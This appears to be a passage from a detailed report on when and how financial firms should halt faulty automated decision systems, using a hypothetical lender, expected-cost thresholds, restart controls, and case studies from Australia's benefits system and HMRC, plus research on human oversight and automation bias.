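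Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces the rule to the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, and gives the threshold as 1 ÷ (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the harm of treating a healthy one. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat if the probability of disease is at least 10%.

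The lender can estimate *p* from its own history. The hourly chart gives about 24 false alarms a year. If it also detects four real faults a year, about 14% of its alarms are real, and an alarm alone justifies a halt. If it detects only two, about 8% are real, and the person on call needs more evidence. The check for empty income fields gives less than one false alarm a year, so even if it detects only one real fault a year, more than half of its alarms are real.

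These are averages over all alarms. The probability is much higher if the supplier changed the feed an hour earlier, and lower if the lender launched an advertising campaign that morning.

The rule applies only when no quick check remains, and usually one does. At 11 p.m. the person on call could open 20 recent refusals and look for missing data. If the payroll feed is broken, there is a 97% chance that at least one is missing its income figure. If the check takes 20 minutes and the fault is real, the software wrongly refuses about seven more people in that time. At a 14% probability of a fault, the delay has an expected cost of less than £1,000, while an immediate full halt has an 86% chance of wasting £20,000. Checking first is therefore worthwhile, as long as the person on call stops after 20 minutes.

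A partial halt is often better still. The lender could hold every refusal until morning and let approvals through. If a needless hold costs only £500, because some letters arrive a few hours late, the threshold falls to about 0.3%, and any of these alarms would justify the hold. A firm does not have to wait for good evidence before ordering a halt that is cheap and easy to reverse.

The loss from waiting also depends on how quickly the firm can recover afterwards. *Serve Now or Improve Later?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to computing capacity for AI agents and points out that faster recovery can reduce the extra loss an early warning prevents. If the lender could review and reverse all 180 refusals by breakfast, waiting would do less harm, and the lender should require stronger evidence before a full halt.

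### What the rule leaves out

The threshold depends on the cost estimates. If waiting would lose £90,000 instead of £180,000, the threshold rises from 10% to 18%, and an alarm with a 14% chance of being real no longer justifies a full halt. The lender should agree its estimates before any alarm occurs, because a manager under pressure at night can find figures that support carrying on.

The threshold also depends on whose losses the lender counts. The lender pays for a needless halt, while applicants bear much of the harm from wrongful refusals. If the lender counted only its own lost profit, and that came to £20,000 over the night, the threshold would be 50%. Staff who followed that calculation would let the software run in cases where it was probably harming people.

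Some harm, such as a lost home or discrimination, can't sensibly be priced. Djulbegovic and colleagues adapt the medical rule by letting patients give harm and benefit different weights. The lender could similarly give harm to applicants double weight, which would lower the threshold from 10% to about 5%. But for signs of discrimination, it is simpler to set a trigger that puts refusals on hold without calculating costs.

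Stopping can also cause harm that money does not fully measure. If a bank halts its payment software on the last day of the month, some customers will not receive their wages in time to pay the rent. For that bank, *C* also includes this harm.

Harm may also grow faster than the number of cases. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* extends the rule to losses that build on one another and finds that a forecast's value depends heavily on how they build. A lender that wrongly refuses 20 people can phone them all the next morning. If it wrongly refuses 2,000, it must also deal with a backlog, a crowded complaints line and probably questions from its supervisor.

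A subtler mistake is to count the same harm twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against defining a disease by the outcome that treatment should prevent, because that outcome then affects both the probability and the loss. The lender should define a "real fault" as the software using wrong data or working incorrectly. If it defined a fault as something that harms many applicants, the size of the harm would enter the calculation twice.

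The rule also assumes that people keep responding to alarms. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, examine this with Aesop's fable about a shepherd boy whose false alarms teach the villagers to ignore him. They value the villagers' wasted time at $60 and the sheep at $600, so the boy should call for help once the probability of a wolf reaches 10%. Up to 90% of his calls could then be false. If false alarms make people less likely to respond, the best threshold is higher. It rises from 10% to 59% under the simple assumption that the share of people who respond equals the warning threshold.

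That assumption is extreme, and the benefit of raising the threshold varies. Roulston and Smith found that it saved less than 5% when strong warnings were rare and people had very little patience with false alarms. Still, the risk that people will lose patience is a good reason not to phone the same manager at night every time a chart crosses a line. Software responds the same way however many false alarms it receives, so the lender can let weak signals start a cheap automatic hold and wake a person only for stronger ones.

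### Automatic and human triggers

Meghji argues that the real question for a bank is whether it would know when to use a kill switch, and that most banks deploying AI have not defined what abnormal behaviour looks like. A firm can define it by listing the triggers for a halt. For each trigger, the firm has to choose whether the system halts automatically or a person decides.

The choice depends mainly on how fast the system can do harm. Meghji imagines an AI agent taking a thousand wrong actions in 20 seconds. If a person took ten minutes to decide whether to halt it, it would take 30,000. No one can decide fast enough, so the firm needs an automatic limit and has to accept the risk of false alarms. The lender's partly broken feed causes only three or four wrongful refusals in ten minutes, so there is time for a person to judge if the evidence is ambiguous.

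The other considerations are how often the alarm is right and how much harm a needless halt would do. An automatic halt suits the empty income fields, since most of those alarms should be real. It also suits a hold on refusals, which would do little harm if the alarm were false. Automatically halting all of a bank's payments would be suitable only if the evidence were very strong or the possible loss enormous.

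The lender's list might look like this.

| Signal | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Five applications without an income in 20 minutes | Software holds all refusals at once |
| Payments | More than 450 loans paid out in an hour, against a usual 350 | Payment system stops paying at once |
| Refusal rate | Cumulative sum above 22 | Person on call decides within 10 minutes |
| Supplier's warning | Notice of a fault in the feed or the model | Person on call decides within 10 minutes |
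| Complaints | Three in a day about the same kind of mistake | Person on call decides within an hour |
| Staff report | Any employee suspects a serious fault | Software holds refusals for 30 minutes while someone looks |

Human reports belong on the list because people notice things that no one thought to measure. An underwriter may see three strange refusals in a morning, or reviewers may start to overturn more of the software's decisions. Customer complaints take longer to arrive, and they may go to another company. Duffus and May recommend that contracts require vendors to pass on complaints that suggest trouble with an AI system. They are especially concerned about debt collection, where a customer may already be in distress when the software makes contact. Bankers in the Wolters Kluwer survey ranked debt collection as the function where AI poses the greatest risk of harm to customers.

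Whenever a person has to decide, the trigger needs a deadline and a default action if nobody answers in time. If the person on call is asleep and the lender waits the full 1.5 hours, its software wrongly refuses another 30 people. Holding refusals automatically after ten minutes without an answer cuts that to three or four. The default should be this partial hold, so that a missed call does not shut down the whole lending business.

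Monitoring can also fail. If the program that counts empty fields crashes, it will report no empty fields, and everything will look healthy. The lender should treat missing monitoring data as an alarm.

### Who may stop the system

Every automated decision system needs a named owner with the authority to halt it. According to ThePrint, the RBI's draft makes the board of directors responsible for AI-driven decisions, but a board cannot convene at short notice whenever a system might need to be halted. It can decide in advance who acts for it, the limits of that person's authority, and which losses the firm is prepared to accept.

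The owner will usually be absent when a fault begins, because a person who works 40 hours a week is away for 76% of the hours in which the lender's software runs. The lender therefore needs deputies to cover nights, weekends and holidays. Each must have the same authority as the owner, so that they can order a halt without first asking the owner for permission.

Deputies miss calls too. If each answers nine calls in ten within ten minutes, calling two at once leaves about one alarm in a hundred unanswered within that time. This assumes they miss calls for unrelated reasons, which would not be the case if both were on the same flight.

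For a vendor's system, the contract has to grant the owner this authority. Duffus and May also want the firm to decide in advance who reports the failure to the regulator. The lender should give that job to someone other than the person handling the halt, who will already be busy.

Offshore oil and gas has a useful model for dividing this authority. Under US federal rules (eCFR), an operator must authorize everyone who works on a facility to stop work that creates an imminent danger, "without fear of reprisal". Anyone who receives the order must comply immediately, and the person in charge of the task must make sure the work stops safely.

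Restarting is harder because only the person with "ultimate work authority" on the facility can decide that the danger has passed, and someone must record the decision in writing as soon as practicable. Everyone must always know who holds this authority, including when it passes to someone else. Hurwitz, writing in *Offshore* magazine, takes the holder to be someone with broader responsibility for safety than the immediate supervisor, which makes it harder for the manager who wants the work finished to restart it alone.

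These rules cover death, serious injury and major environmental damage, so a lender has no reason to copy them word for word. But making it easier to stop a system than to restart it suits lending well. A mistaken halt costs the lender £20,000 and lasts only until the lender restarts the software, while a mistaken restart exposes applicants again to a fault the lender already knows about.

One person should be able to stop the system, but restarting it should require two. If each of two people answers within ten minutes nine times in ten, the lender can reach at least one of them 99% of the time, but both only 81% of the time. Requiring two people to stop the system would therefore delay the stop beyond ten minutes on almost one night in five. A delay matters much less for a restart, because the fallback is already running. One of the two people approving a restart should come from outside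 the business that earns money from the system, such as from the risk department.

### Who may overrule them

When people disagree about a halt, the protocol should let an order to stop override an order to continue. If the person on call decides to let the software run, the head of compliance can still halt it. This rule would also settle what happens when a compliance officer asks for a halt and a trader refuses, which EU trading rules leave open.

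The same rule should apply regardless of seniority. Suppose a deputy halts the software, and the head of lending, who has a sales target to meet by midnight, orders a restart. The head of lending can present evidence that the alarm was false, but the restart still needs the second signature. If the chief executive could cancel a halt alone, staff would soon learn to call the chief executive first.

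A halt can become dangerous, for example if it blocks wages or disables fraud screening. The bank then needs someone who can act at once, without waiting for two people to agree on a full restart. The offshore rules let the person with ultimate authority take whatever action they judge most effective in an emergency. A bank could name one senior risk manager who may narrow a halt, for example by releasing wage payments while everything else stays blocked, and who must write down the reason. Restarting the whole system would still take two people.

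### Protection for people who stop in good faith

Without protection, staff have good reason to wait before halting the software, because a needless halt leaves them with a visible £20,000 mistake to explain the next morning. If they let a faulty system run, they can usually say that the evidence was unclear, and they may never be questioned.

Punishing staff for needless halts would also contradict the lender's own rule. If the lender wants staff to halt at a probability of 10%, up to nine in ten of the halts they order at that level will turn out to be needless, even though the staff followed the rule.

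The decision should be judged on whether it was reasonable given what the person knew at the time. Jefferson Lab's *Stop Work and Re-Start for Safety Program*, from a US national physics laboratory, cites a federal rule with a similar standard. The rule lets workers decline a task if they reasonably believe that it may pose an imminent risk of physical harm, even if they turn out to be wrong.

The lender's written policy should promise that nobody will lose pay, a bonus or a promotion over a halt ordered in good faith. The promise does not cover anyone who halts the software to spite a colleague, or who keeps halting it after seeing clear evidence that nothing is wrong. The owner's response to the first false alarm matters more than the policy's wording, because the policy will have little effect if the first person to rely on it is treated coldly.

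### Does wide authority bring needless halts?

One objection to letting more people stop a system is that it will stop more often for no reason, and research on robots gives this some support. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested alarms that warn when a simulated robot arm is about to fail, so that an operator can stop and reset it. Even with an ideal alarm that caught every failure immediately, needless resets outweighed the savings once false alarms exceeded 2.0% to 3.3% of the runs that would have succeeded.

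The real alarms scored better on the usual accuracy measures in 61 of 75 comparisons, but acting on them gave better results than leaving the robot alone in none of 15 comparisons. A firm that buys a fault detector because of its accuracy score could therefore get one whose alarms do not improve results when acted on.

The lender can tolerate more false alarms than the robot experiment could. In that experiment, a failed attempt meant only some lost time and another try, so stopping early saved little. The lender loses nine times as much by ignoring a real fault as by halting needlessly, so it can accept up to nine needless halts for every real fault it catches.

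Letting all 60 underwriters order a full halt could cost the lender more than it saves. If each ordered one needless halt every five years, the lender would have 12 a year, costing £240,000, while catching one real fault would save £180,000. If the underwriters could only hold refusals for a short time, at £500 per hold, the same 12 mistakes would cost £6,000 a year, and catching one real fault would save enough to cover 30 years of such mistakes.

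The lender should therefore let fewer people order the more disruptive halt. Any employee may start the 30-minute hold on refusals, but only the owner, the deputies on duty and named people in risk and compliance may stop the whole system. This leaves that decision to people who know the thresholds, and still lets an underwriter who sees something strange act at once.

Past failures also suggest that halting too late is a greater danger than halting needlessly. At Knight and Citigroup, staff failed to act on early warnings. But needless halts rarely lead to published investigations, so these two cases cannot show how often they happen.

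The lender should keep its own count of needless full halts and real faults. If it finds more than nine needless halts for each real fault, halts are costing it more than they save. It should first look at the alarms that prompted the needless halts, since replacing a noisy chart with a better check costs less than taking away people's authority to stop the system.

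## What happens to the work after a halt, and how does the system restart?

After a halt, applications, payments and claims keep arriving, and legal deadlines still apply. Some of the hypothetical lender's applicants will lose a house if they wait. Halting a bank's fraud screening either delays payments such as wages and rent or lets fraud through. If an insurer halts its claims software, a family whose kitchen has burned down may wait weeks for the money to repair it.

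### How long a service can stay down

The UK's operational resilience rules require a firm to set an impact tolerance, or limit on disruption, for each important service. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Building operational resilience* defines it as the first point at which disruption would cause intolerable harm to consumers or risk to market integrity. Each limit should include a maximum length of time. According to the regulators' text in ACT Wiki's *Impact tolerance*, a reference page for company treasurers, time alone may not be enough, so a firm can also limit the number of customers or transactions affected.

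Suppose these rules cover the lender, and it sets limits of 24 hours and 2,000 delayed loans for paying out approved loans. At 350 approvals an hour, a halt that blocks payouts reaches the 2,000-loan limit in under six hours, so the lender needs a fallback for payouts before then.

Deciding new applications may not count as an important service, because applicants can try another lender. The Financial Conduct Authority's *SYSC 15A.2 Operational resilience requirements* list the availability of other providers among the factors a firm should consider, and tell firms to assess each service separately. Limits must also suit peak demand, so a bank that pays most wages at the end of the month should base its limit on that day.

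A UK firm should generally not restart faulty software to stay within its limit if doing so would increase the risk of harm to clients or break another rule. It must still be able to stay within the limit, so the limit determines how quickly its fallback must start. If it exceeds the limit, it has to tell the FCA. A UK firm therefore has more freedom to keep a faulty system off than a Singapore bank, which is allowed a fixed four hours of downtime a year.

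The rules also allow a firm to resume a degraded service before the repair is complete if doing so is better than keeping the service closed. Most fallbacks are degraded services because they are slower or cruder than the system they replace.

### Four fallbacks

The table compares the lender's options. The time per case for underwriters assumes an eight-hour day.

| Fallback | Speed | Capacity | Main risk |
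|---|---|---:|---|
| Underwriters | About 12 minutes a case | 2,400 a day | Too few trained people |
| Simple rules | Seconds | 12,000 a day | Crude decisions about whole groups |
| Earlier model | Seconds, once it is running | 12,000 a day | Same faulty data |
| No decision | Immediate | No limit | Delay and missed deadlines |

People can notice an odd case and ask for a missing document only if they know the work. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, began a large exercise in August 2025 to find people who had moved abroad and still claimed child benefit. It had planned to use experienced staff, but they were not available in time. It used temporary staff instead and dropped an early check of employment records that it thought too difficult for them, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). In a pilot, that check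 had removed 12% of the cases before HMRC contacted anyone. A lender that plans to borrow call-centre staff should find out before a halt which judgements they can make.

Simple rules are fast and easy to explain. The lender could approve small loans to existing customers who have never missed a payment and send everyone else to an underwriter. But the underwriters could keep up only if the rules decided 80% of applications, and simple rules that decide so many will get a lot of them wrong.

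During the pandemic, Bank of America paid unemployment benefits onto prepaid cards for several US states. From the fall of 2020 to mid-2021, it stopped properly investigating cardholders' reports of unauthorised transactions and relied on a fraud filter that froze accounts automatically based on a simple set of flags (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million*). The CFPB found it unfair to reject reports and freeze accounts solely on the filter's results. The bank was not replacing a halted system, but a firm with a growing queue faces the same temptation to use simple rules in place of people. Rules are safer as a fallback when they only approve clear cases or pass cases to a person.

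An earlier model is in theory the most attractive option because it can handle the full volume. It helps if the fault is in the new model's code but, like a rollback, does not help with the lender's broken feed. Before switching, the lender should run the earlier model on a few hundred of that day's applications, without letting its decisions take effect, and compare the results with a normal day's. The model may also be out of date, which matters more for fraud, where criminals change their methods, than for mortgages. If a vendor has withdrawn its model altogether, there may be no earlier version to run.

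Making no decision works well for some systems. If the lender halts software that lowers customers' credit limits, the limits stay as they are and no customer is worse off that day. If it halts software that decides loan applications, the applications pile up. When a fraud model has deteriorated, the JFSC suggests falling back on rules-based or manual controls, since making no decision about possible fraud would leave customers unprotected or their money stuck.

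### The lender's capacity

The underwriters can decide 2,400 of the 12,000 applications that arrive each day, so a full halt of one day leaves 9,600 waiting. Once the software takes new applications again, the underwriters need four days to clear the queue. If they work in order of arrival, the last applicant in the queue waits the full four days:

**Longest wait = length of halt × (daily arrivals − daily capacity) ÷ daily capacity**

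The longest wait for the lender's applicants is four times the length of the halt. If the lender wants nobody to wait more than two days, a full halt can last only 12 hours. The 30 days that US law generally allows for a decision would permit a halt of seven and a half days, though many good applicants would have gone to another lender long before the 30 days were up.

These figures assume that the underwriters put all other work aside, work every day of the week and judge as well under pressure as usual. If half of them are on holiday, capacity falls to 1,200 and the longest wait rises to nine times the length of the halt. The lender should therefore base the calculation on the staff it could call in on a bad weekend.

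A partial halt can avoid a backlog. Suppose the fault affects only the 15% of applicants whose income figures come through one payroll company. The lender sends those 1,800 applications a day to its underwriters, who can decide 2,400, and lets the software handle the rest. No queue forms, so the partial halt can last as long as the repair takes. The underwriters can keep up with at most 20% of applicants. At 25%, they would receive 3,000 applications a day, 600 more than they can decide.

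Holding every refusal is a good first response at night, but it does not work for long. Even at the normal refusal rate, reviewers would receive 3,600 cases a day and could decide only 2,400. By morning the lender needs to know which refusals are in doubt.

### What a partial halt requires

The lender can halt part of the system only if it can identify the affected cases before the software decides them. Each application might have a field that names the payroll company, and the gateway must be able to divert applications based on it. If the fault has also corrupted that field, the lender has to sort cases another way, such as by the route they arrived on.

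The lender must also have good evidence that the remaining cases are sound. If the problem is missing incomes, it can check quickly by searching the database. A fault inside the model is harder to trace, and the lender may have to check a random sample by hand. If underwriters examine 300 cases outside the suspect group and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce such a clean sample only about 5% of the time. But a 1% error rate would still affect 102 of the 10,200 applications the software handles each day, so the lender should keep sampling throughout the partial halt.

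If the lender cannot confidently identify who is affected, it should halt everything first and narrow the halt as evidence comes in. If it starts with a small group and widens the halt each time another fault appears, people outside that group remain exposed to faulty decisions.

### Finding and correcting earlier decisions

The alarm records when the lender noticed the fault, which may be long after it began. To find the start, the lender can search the feed's history for the first run of empty fields and compare that time with the supplier's record of changes. If the times differ, the lender should use the earlier one. For a fault that can't be detected in individual cases, each extra hour adds about 150 refusals to the review, but this is a small amount of extra work to avoid missing anyone.

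Suppose the fault ran for eight hours before the halt. The lender decided 4,000 applications in that time and refused 1,620 of them. If it kept the input data for each decision, it can pick out the 600 refusals with a missing income without reviewing the other 1,020. It would normally have approved 420 of the 600. During the partial halt, the underwriters still have capacity for 600 more cases a day, so they can review the whole group in one day.

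The JFSC uses "auditability" to mean the ability to reconstruct an outcome from the inputs, the system version, its output and any human override. Without the input records, reviewing all 1,620 refusals at 600 a day would take nearly three days.

To rerun a case, the lender obtains the correct income and puts the application through a copy of the software that cannot send letters or money. The lender should use the facts as they stood on the original date. An applicant who was wrongly refused may since have taken an expensive loan elsewhere, and counting that debt would penalise them for the lender's mistake.

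The lender then has to tell the applicant. A useful letter gives the date of the wrong decision, explains what went wrong, states the new decision and tells the applicant how to claim for other losses. If the lender is paying compensation, the letter should state the amount and explain how the lender calculated it. Applicants with an urgent purchase need a telephone call before the letter.

Reversing a wrongful refusal may take more than a new offer. The lender should correct any wrong information it sent to credit bureaus and consider the extra interest paid by applicants who borrowed elsewhere. If an applicant lost a house to another buyer, the lender has to compensate for that loss as far as money can. Wrongful approvals are harder to undo, because the borrower may have spent the money. The lender will usually have to honour those loans and help anyone who cannot afford the repayments.

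### Australia's cancelled benefits

Australia paused part of an automated benefits system in 2024 and was still dealing with the consequences at the end of 2026. Its Targeted Compliance Framework requires people on income support to do tasks such as applying for jobs. If they repeatedly failed to do these tasks, the government could cancel their payments. Anyone whose payment was cancelled lost four weeks' money and had to reapply.

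Until April 2022, the law required officials to reduce or cancel the payments of people who persistently failed to meet their obligations without a reasonable excuse. An amendment then gave officials a choice, which meant they had to consider each person's circumstances first. Nobody changed the software, so it went on cancelling payments automatically. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found these cancellations unlawful. Because the fault began with a change in the law, searching the software's change log would not have revealed when it started.

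| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 8, 2022 | The amendment takes effect; automatic cancellations continue |
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers, advising on another matter, raise the problem |
| July 4, 2024 | The employment department pauses these cancellations |
| September 24, 2024 | It pauses cancellations under a second legal provision |
| June 5, 2025 | It begins contacting the people affected |
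| December 1, 2025 | 604 people have received A$872,963.80 |
| October 26, 2026 | Two paused parts of the framework resume |

The software made 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but about 16% of those using the employment service, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

Most of the avoidable harm came from delay. The department paused the cancellations almost ten months after it first heard of the problem. The Commonwealth Ombudsman accepted that it was unclear whether the department should have acted in September 2023, but concluded that draft legal advice in March 2024 gave it enough reason to act. By waiting, the department left job seekers to bear the risk that the cancellations were unlawful.

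The pause was also incomplete. The department left the second provision running for almost 12 more weeks, and another 45 people automatically lost payments under it. A lender would make the same mistake if it shut down its letter printer but forgot to stop its email service.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures* describes a two-stage review of each cancellation after the pause. Officials first checked existing records and repaid people if the original decision had overlooked relevant information. They then wrote to the others to ask about their circumstances at the time, such as illness or a lack of transport.

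The Commonwealth Ombudsman judged this approach neither fair nor reasonable. Some people were asked to find evidence from more than three years earlier to correct the government's own error. The first letter left out the date of the cancellation and the reason for it, and the final letter left out the amount they would receive. Anyone with further losses, such as the cost of a loan, had to make a separate claim.

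The department went case by case because its compensation scheme required it to establish each person's actual loss. Yet paying everyone might have been cheap. By December 2025 officials had recommended about A$936,000 for 651 people, an average of roughly A$1,440 each. Paying the other 313 the same average would have added about A$450,000. The Ombudsman's first report had recommended that the agencies consider options for repairing errors on a large scale as well as one at a time.

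### A faster repair in the UK

HMRC's child benefit exercise shows how a bulk repair can work. Between August and October 2025, HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 people, based on matches with travel records. Some had cancelled their trips, and others had flown out and come home by ferry or across the Irish land border. HMRC says that staff made the decisions, so this was not an automated decision system as defined here. But staff relied on the matches, and the errors spread in much the same way.

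At the end of October, HMRC stopped opening new cases and ran a simplified version of the employment check it had dropped. By mid-November, HMRC had used this check to restore 5,327 people's payments automatically, without asking them for anything. It also let people confirm by phone that they still lived in the UK. By the end of December, it had finished 93% of the cases in which it found the person eligible, according to the National Audit Office.

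The faster process was probably somewhat less accurate. The simplified check was less thorough and favoured the claimant, and the telephone calls required no documents. HMRC confirmed 38% of the cases as ineligible, against 54% in the pilot, and thinks the telephone route explains the difference. A lender could also trade some accuracy for speed by approving small loans at once and checking large ones fully, since a wrongly approved small loan costs it little.

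The first results of a repair can also mislead. Monthly figures from HMRC's chief executive (Marks, 2026) show that only 8% of the cases closed by the end of November were ineligible. By July 2026 the share had risen to 39%, because eligible cases closed much faster. If the lender finds that 90% of its first hundred reviewed refusals were wrong, it should not assume the same rate for the rest.

### When the system may restart

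Before restarting the software, the lender must first know what caused the failure. If income data resumes and nobody knows why it stopped, it can stop again the next night. The lender may still have to restart before it fully understands the cause, for instance if the queue is causing serious harm. It should then add a control that works whatever the cause, such as sending every application with missing income data to an underwriter.

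Next, the lender tests the repair on the 600 affected applications. The repaired software should approve about 420 of them, and the lender should investigate any decision that differs from the underwriters'. The lender should also rerun the 3,400 applications that the fault did not affect. If any of those decisions change, the repair has had an unintended effect.

Australia's benefits system had this problem. In August and September 2023, the department released fixes for two earlier software errors that had kept people in the penalty stage of the framework for too long. The fixes caused a third error, which wrongly applied 99 penalties to 73 people. The department identified it the following February.

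The two people who approve the restart should then examine the results, and at least one of them should have had no part in the repair. Their approval should cover the law and the firm's policy as well as the code, since Australia's software could have passed every technical test and still cancelled payments unlawfully. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025), the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations committed the government to keeping cancellations paused until it could clearly demonstrate that the process complied with the law. The department also promised that people would consider each job seeker's circumstances before any payment was reduced or cancelled.

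The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations is restarting in stages. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan, the department's secretary and most senior official, made the first stage depend on successful system tests and other checks. On October 26, 2026, officials resumed one kind of suspension and cancellations under the second provision. The department expects the other paused provisions, including the one behind the 985 cancellations, to return in early 2027. It could pause cancellations for two and a half years because people kept their money in the meantime, whereas a bank could not keep its payment software off for that long.

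HMRC's return was faster and more tightly controlled. It had opened 5,240 cases in a week at its peak in October 2025, but it restarted in March 2026 with 50 a week, and a separate team checked the handling of every case. People now had a month to reply before HMRC suspended anything. It went up to 100 cases a week in the second half of April and later moved to normal operation. By July 27 it had opened almost 4,100 new cases but closed only about 650, so it had little evidence on how most cases would end.

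The lender can use the same method for the 1,800 affected applications a day. At first the software proposes each decision, and an underwriter must approve it before it takes effect. If the results are good, the software decides 600 a day alone while the underwriters handle the other 1,200. Only after that does the software decide all 1,800. These stages will expose faults that show quickly, such as wrongful refusals, but probably not bad loans.

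Triggers should be tighter while the system is returning to service. The lender's usual trigger is five empty income fields in 20 minutes. While the software handles 25 of these applications an hour, the lender could stop it after two empty fields within an hour. A healthy feed would set off this tighter trigger by chance about once every 17 days. If the fault recurred, the software would stop after about five minutes on average, instead of 12 with the usual trigger.

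After a full halt, the firm needs to limit how quickly the software processes the queue. If all 9,600 waiting applications were released at once and the repair had failed, the software could make thousands of wrong decisions before anyone noticed. At 500 queued applications an hour, on top of the usual 500 new ones, it would clear the queue in about 19 hours.

Before the lender clears the queue at 1,000 applications an hour, it must also adjust its charts. Each hour, its cumulative sum adds the number of refusals and subtracts 160, with an alarm if the total exceeds 22. Healthy software refuses about 300 of every 1,000 applications, so the total would rise by about 140 in the first hour and trigger another halt. Subtracting 320 an hour until the queue clears would prevent this.

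## How does a halt work alongside human review?

A halt stops the whole system, while a reviewer usually handles one case at a time. A firm needs both because a reviewer can correct an unfair refusal without fixing the fault that caused it.

The FSB's June draft lists six common forms of human oversight. It does not specify the volume or speed at which each stops working, but the hypothetical lender's figures give a rough idea.

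### Six forms of oversight

With a **human in the loop**, a person approves every decision. The FSB suggests this where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim. The lender's underwriters could review only a fifth of its applications. Review can also be too slow, since an underwriter takes 12 minutes over a case and a card payment in a shop has to clear in seconds.

A firm can sometimes have people approve the rules instead of the individual decisions. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes a large bank that monitors more than 80 million signals a day for fraud. Even at one second per signal, checking them all would take nearly 2,800 people working eight-hour days. An AI agent at the bank proposes new fraud-detection rules, and analysts approve each one before it goes live.

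**AI in the loop** means that software monitors the system and people respond to the monitor's alerts. The number of reviewers needed depends mainly on how many alerts there are, rather than how many decisions the system makes. If the monitor flagged 2% of the lender's applications, the 240 alerts a day would occupy six underwriters. At 20%, the alerts would occupy all 60. The monitor is also of little use if it relies on the same faulty data as the system it checks.

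A **human on the loop** steps in periodically or when something needs attention. The FSB's example is a chatbot that answers routine questions and passes frustrated customers to a person. If a human on the loop needs two minutes to notice a fault and step in, the lender's software will decide about 17 more applications. At Knight Capital, the same delay would have let the router trade another $300 million of shares.

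A **human in command** decides how much a system may do alone and sets its limits. The lender's head of risk might let an agent pay out loans of up to £10,000 without approval. Such a rule can cover any number of payments, but the person who set it reacts slowly. If the head of risk reviews the limit once a month, the lender will decide about 360,000 applications between reviews.

An automatic kill switch works at almost any volume and speed, as in algorithmic trading. It is impractical when the fallback cannot handle the work, or when so few cases are wrong that stopping every case would do more harm than the errors do.

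**Contestability** lets customers appeal a decision, such as a loan refusal they suspect was biased. If 5% of the 3,600 people the lender refuses each day appealed, five underwriters could handle the 180 appeals, but if two-thirds appealed, the appeals would take up the whole team's time. An appeal also comes too late for some decisions, such as freezing an account on the day the rent is due.

### What each can do alone

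Only a halt protects people whose cases nobody has looked at. When the payroll company's data goes missing, the lender's software wrongly refuses 20 people an hour. An underwriter can decide five cases an hour, so four underwriters who received exactly those cases could reverse the refusals as fast as the software made them. If the corrections went out before the refusal letters, no customer would complain, and the lender could carry on for weeks with the data feed still broken.

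Only case review can correct a single bad decision by a system that is working as designed. Suppose a lending system rejects an applicant because her income looks low after parental leave. An underwriter can read her employer's letter and approve the loan. Halting the system would delay other applicants without correcting her rejection.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires both a means of stopping the system and a means of overriding a single output. The ability to override is useful only if the reviewer notices that the output is wrong.

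### Do reviewers catch faults?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without judging it for oneself. It leads people to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, or to follow a wrong recommendation when other evidence contradicts it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes flight-simulation experiments, published by Linda Skitka and colleagues in 1999, in which people with an automated aid checked other information less. Expertise only partly protects against this problem. The book also cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system showed them a wrong answer.

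*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo et al., 2024) reports two experiments in which people judged defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice made them less accurate, particularly when they saw it before forming their own judgement.

Reviewers can miss more of an automated system's errors when disagreeing with it takes more effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check an AI system's suggestions. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. People who were sceptical of AI caught more of the errors. An underwriter who can agree with one click but must write a paragraph to disagree faces a similar temptation to accept the system's decision.

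*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges frequently override algorithmic recommendations. In a 2019 laboratory study it covers, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

Reviewers who often override an algorithm may not be improving its decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied real bail decisions in the US. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have, and the other 10% did better. The better judges seem to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. A lender should therefore ask whether its underwriters have relevant information that the software lacks. If they see only the score and the data the software uses, their overrides will probably add little.

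Human reviewers often have information that the algorithm lacks. In a randomised trial of an algorithm-assisted advising programme at Georgia State University, about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context outside the algorithm, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026).

None of these experiments reproduces a lender's review desk. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that research on oversight consists mostly of theory and controlled studies of artificial tasks. The studies show that a reviewer's presence is weak evidence of a safeguard, but they give no error rate that a lender could use in its calculations, so the lender has to measure its own.

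### Checking the reviewers

A reliable system is hard to supervise because its mistakes are rare. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging AI output and finds that it is difficult to give useful help to reviewers who know a system is usually right. If the lender's software is wrong in 1% of cases, an underwriter who checks 40 a day encounters a mistake about once every two and a half days. After a few weeks of agreeing with the software, the underwriter needs some discipline to keep reading the files.

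The FSB's draft suggests rewarding reviewers for the quality of their decisions. A bonus for speed rewards agreeing with the system, which is nearly always quicker than disagreeing. The draft also suggests that a system show a confidence level for each output, or prompt a person for input in particular situations. To keep monitoring objective, it recommends assigning the work to staff who did not help design or develop the system.

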